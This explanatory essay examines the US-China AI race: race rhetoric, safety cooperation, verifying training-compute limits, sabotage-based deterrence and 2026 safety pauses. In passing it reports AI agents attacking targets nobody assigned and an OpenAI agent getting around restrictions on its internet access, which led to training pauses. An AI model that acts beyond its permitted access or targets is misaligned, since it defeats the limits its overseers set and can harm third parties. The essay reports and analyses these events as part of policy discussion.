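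American companies have had reasons to promote the idea of an AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, traces their use of it to 2018. That year, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting work on technologies such as facial recognition could leave America behind Chinese competitors. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". His company had won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws later ran advertisements with the same message about China, according to Lawfare.

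These examples show that people with something to gain have used the fear of China, but not that the fear is wrong. Transformer acknowledges that some of those who express it are sincere. The same argument can also support opposite policies. The Biden administration used it to justify chip controls, while Trump's advisers have used it to justify chip sales and lighter regulation.

Some Chinese developers now describe their own work as a race too. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote that other companies would keep developing AI even if he stopped, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* reports that he also compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Most of the comments on his blog supported him. Liu is only one researcher, but according to ChinaTalk,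 Chinese developers increasingly believe that American AI companies are motivated only by hostility to China.

Chinese state media also rejected Amodei's proposal. Global Times called it an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei's essay had asked for eventual cooperation with China but also called for keeping it as far behind as possible. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci adds that hostile descriptions can reduce support for cooperation at home. He cites a study that found they make the public less willing to work with an adversary against a common threat, though the study didn't test political leaders.

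The effect on governments is harder to see. Trump and Xi agreed to an AI dialogue less than two weeks after Amodei's essay appeared, and they met in Shenzhen days after Washington issued its rule on rented chips. Race talk and controls haven't made agreements impossible. They may have kept the agreements vague, but disputes over Taiwan, trade and spying would probably have made them vague anyway.

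A government can restrict chip exports because it fears their military use without claiming that one country must dominate AI. Chinese officials would still object to the restrictions, but they would have less reason to think that the United States meant to hold China back permanently.

### What rivals can safely share

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on safety while preparing for war with each other. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The designs could be explained without revealing how the weapons worked, and both countries benefited if neither had an accident. The two countries later worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests.

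In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) asked whether joint work in different areas of AI safety would advance dangerous capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a rival an opportunity for sabotage.

| Area | Example | Main danger | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's security, or a partner builds in a way to cheat | More suitable |
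| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments push standards that favour their own companies | More suitable |
| Infrastructure | Shared computing power for safety research | A partner uses it to build stronger models | Harder |
| Evaluations | Joint tests for help with biological weapons | The tests expose sensitive security information | Harder |

Protocols are relatively safe because they mostly record what both sides already know. A shared definition of an AI incident would also fill a gap in the channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to create in September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hopes the two countries will share methods for testing models, which is riskier, at least where the tests concern weapons or cyberattacks.

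Bucknall and colleagues compared the risks of cooperation but didn't measure its benefits, so the safest subjects may not be the most useful. They don't advise governments to avoid the harder areas. Researchers have more experience of cooperation than officials do. China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers since 2017, including on AI safety, although most American safety papers have no foreign author.

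### Verifying a limit on training

A treaty that limited training would need much more than shared definitions. Suppose it capped each training run at 10^26 operations, the level at which President Biden's 2023 executive order required American companies to report a run. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and if a large cluster achieves 40% of that, each chip manages roughly 4 × 10^14:

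10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

That is about 32,000 H100s running for 90 days. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they would need around 45 megawatts, as much as a small town uses. A run of that size would be difficult to hide from satellites and electricity records, but other countries would also have to be sure that an ordinary-looking data centre wasn't doing the forbidden training.

Inspectors would first need to know reliably how many advanced chips each country has and where they are. They would then need records of what the chips had computed, and a way to confirm that nobody had altered the records or run part of the job elsewhere. Bucknall and colleagues say that methods for verifying how AI chips are used are still at an early stage. The methods would have to withstand physical tampering, or governments would have to back them up with other measures, such as spot checks on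 chip shipments.

An inspector counting chips to verify an agreement may also learn how a data centre protects itself, and a government that helps design the monitoring software could hide a flaw that lets it cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find faults. The Open Skies Treaty handled a similar problem by requiring countries to use certified cameras and sensors of a fixed resolution when flying over each other's territory.

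Smuggling makes even the first step harder. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China differ by enough chips for about 40 of the runs in the example. An honest declaration would also require China to admit that it has many chips that Washington says it obtained illegally.

Changes in how AI models are trained also make limits on training harder to enforce. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that the initial stage of training will fall from 67% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026, while later stages will rise from about 5% to 55%. Much of the work in those later stages consists of running the model, so an inspector could mistake it for serving customers. A cap on single large training runs would miss some of it.

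*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 essay collection from Perry World House, concludes that traditional arms control suits AGI poorly and proposes alternatives, including an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian uses. Kumari reports that Amodei would accept an agreement with China only if both sides could verify it well, or if it were so narrow that cheating wouldn't bring a decisive military advantage. A ban on certain dangerous uses could qualify. A general limit on the speed of AI development is the hardest case, because a country might gain so much by secretly breaking it.

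Even perfect inspection wouldn't make China want such a limit. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to reject any agreement that would keep it permanently in second place, and thinks Washington will need threats as well as offers to get a mutual deal. That is a problem for Amodei, who wants to preserve a lead during a slowdown, the condition China would least like to accept.

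### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Alexandr Wang and Eric Schmidt, describes how rivals might restrain each other without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Schmidt chaired the American commission that warned about China's AI in 2021. The paper calls the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could start a nuclear war and survive.

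Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that if one country made a bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and bomb the data centres if those failed. A government that expected this would have little reason to try. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make the threat clearer, keep data centres away from cities, consider mutual inspections, and keep advanced chips from terrorists and other rogue actors.

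Critics, including analysts at RAND, doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a bid for superintelligence could look like companies' everyday AI research, especially now that they use AI to build new models. A government would have to guess when its rival had gone too far. It might strike too early, or find that the rival had already copied the model to another site. Other critics point out that nuclear deterrence worked partly through luck, and would rather strengthen safeguards than encourage governments to plan attacks.

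The proposal is somewhat persuasive as a warning. China and the United States probably could disrupt each other's data centres, and neither would calmly accept the other gaining overwhelming power. But bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centre could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. Deterrence would be more stable if both governments could inspect each other's large training runs, but that again depends on solving the problem of verification.

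### Safety practice in Chinese laboratories

In a passage quoted by Bauschard, Amodei says Chinese projects would take risks with AI that American companies are "carefully preventing". But his own essay describes American AI agents attacking targets that nobody had told them to attack, and reports less severe incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere in the industry.

Public evidence suggests that Chinese developers do less safety work than American ones. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against unsafe AI development, gave DeepSeek and Zhipu failing grades for safety. No American company scored above a C+. The institute relied heavily on what companies publish, which counts against those that disclose little. The ChinaTalk article on a slowdown also cites evidence that Chinese developers tend to rush new models out, while OpenAI and Anthropic often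 keep theirs inside the company for months.

Some Chinese developers show signs of caution. Bucknall and colleagues note that several leading developers have signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by a think tank under China's industry ministry. Zhipu also delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights, but Kimi K3 has weak safeguards. Chinese law requires companies to test public chatbots, though regulators have focused more on political and other prohibited content than on loss of control.

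Open weights make these differences matter more, because nobody can recall a dangerous model after people have downloaded it. It could then cause harm anywhere, whichever country was ahead.

### What the fear of China has changed

American companies paused some of their work in 2026 without waiting for China. In August OpenAI said it had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

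OpenAI went further in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The company said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal.

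These decisions show that American companies sometimes stop despite the argument that "China won't stop." But the companies were responding to failures in their own systems, and the pauses whose length they disclosed lasted weeks, much shorter than the American lead. Nobody has yet tested whether a company would accept a delay long enough for a Chinese competitor to overtake it.

Fear of China has had a clearer effect on the White House. Alberto reports that after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported his call to slow down, and OpenAI agreed to admit outside evaluators. Trump rejected the call, arguing that the United States must not lose its lead and that "whoever wins AI wins". He had opposed strict AI regulation for other reasons too, so China may have been a convenient argument as well as a real concern.

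His refusal matters because Amodei's second step needs the government's help. Competitors that agree to slow down may break competition law, so without that help each company has to act alone and risk losing customers to the others. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the race for market share and investors' money is already likely to produce the worst outcomes, and doubts that the companies should police themselves. He points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed the rules. An agreement with Beijing would not end the race between American companies.
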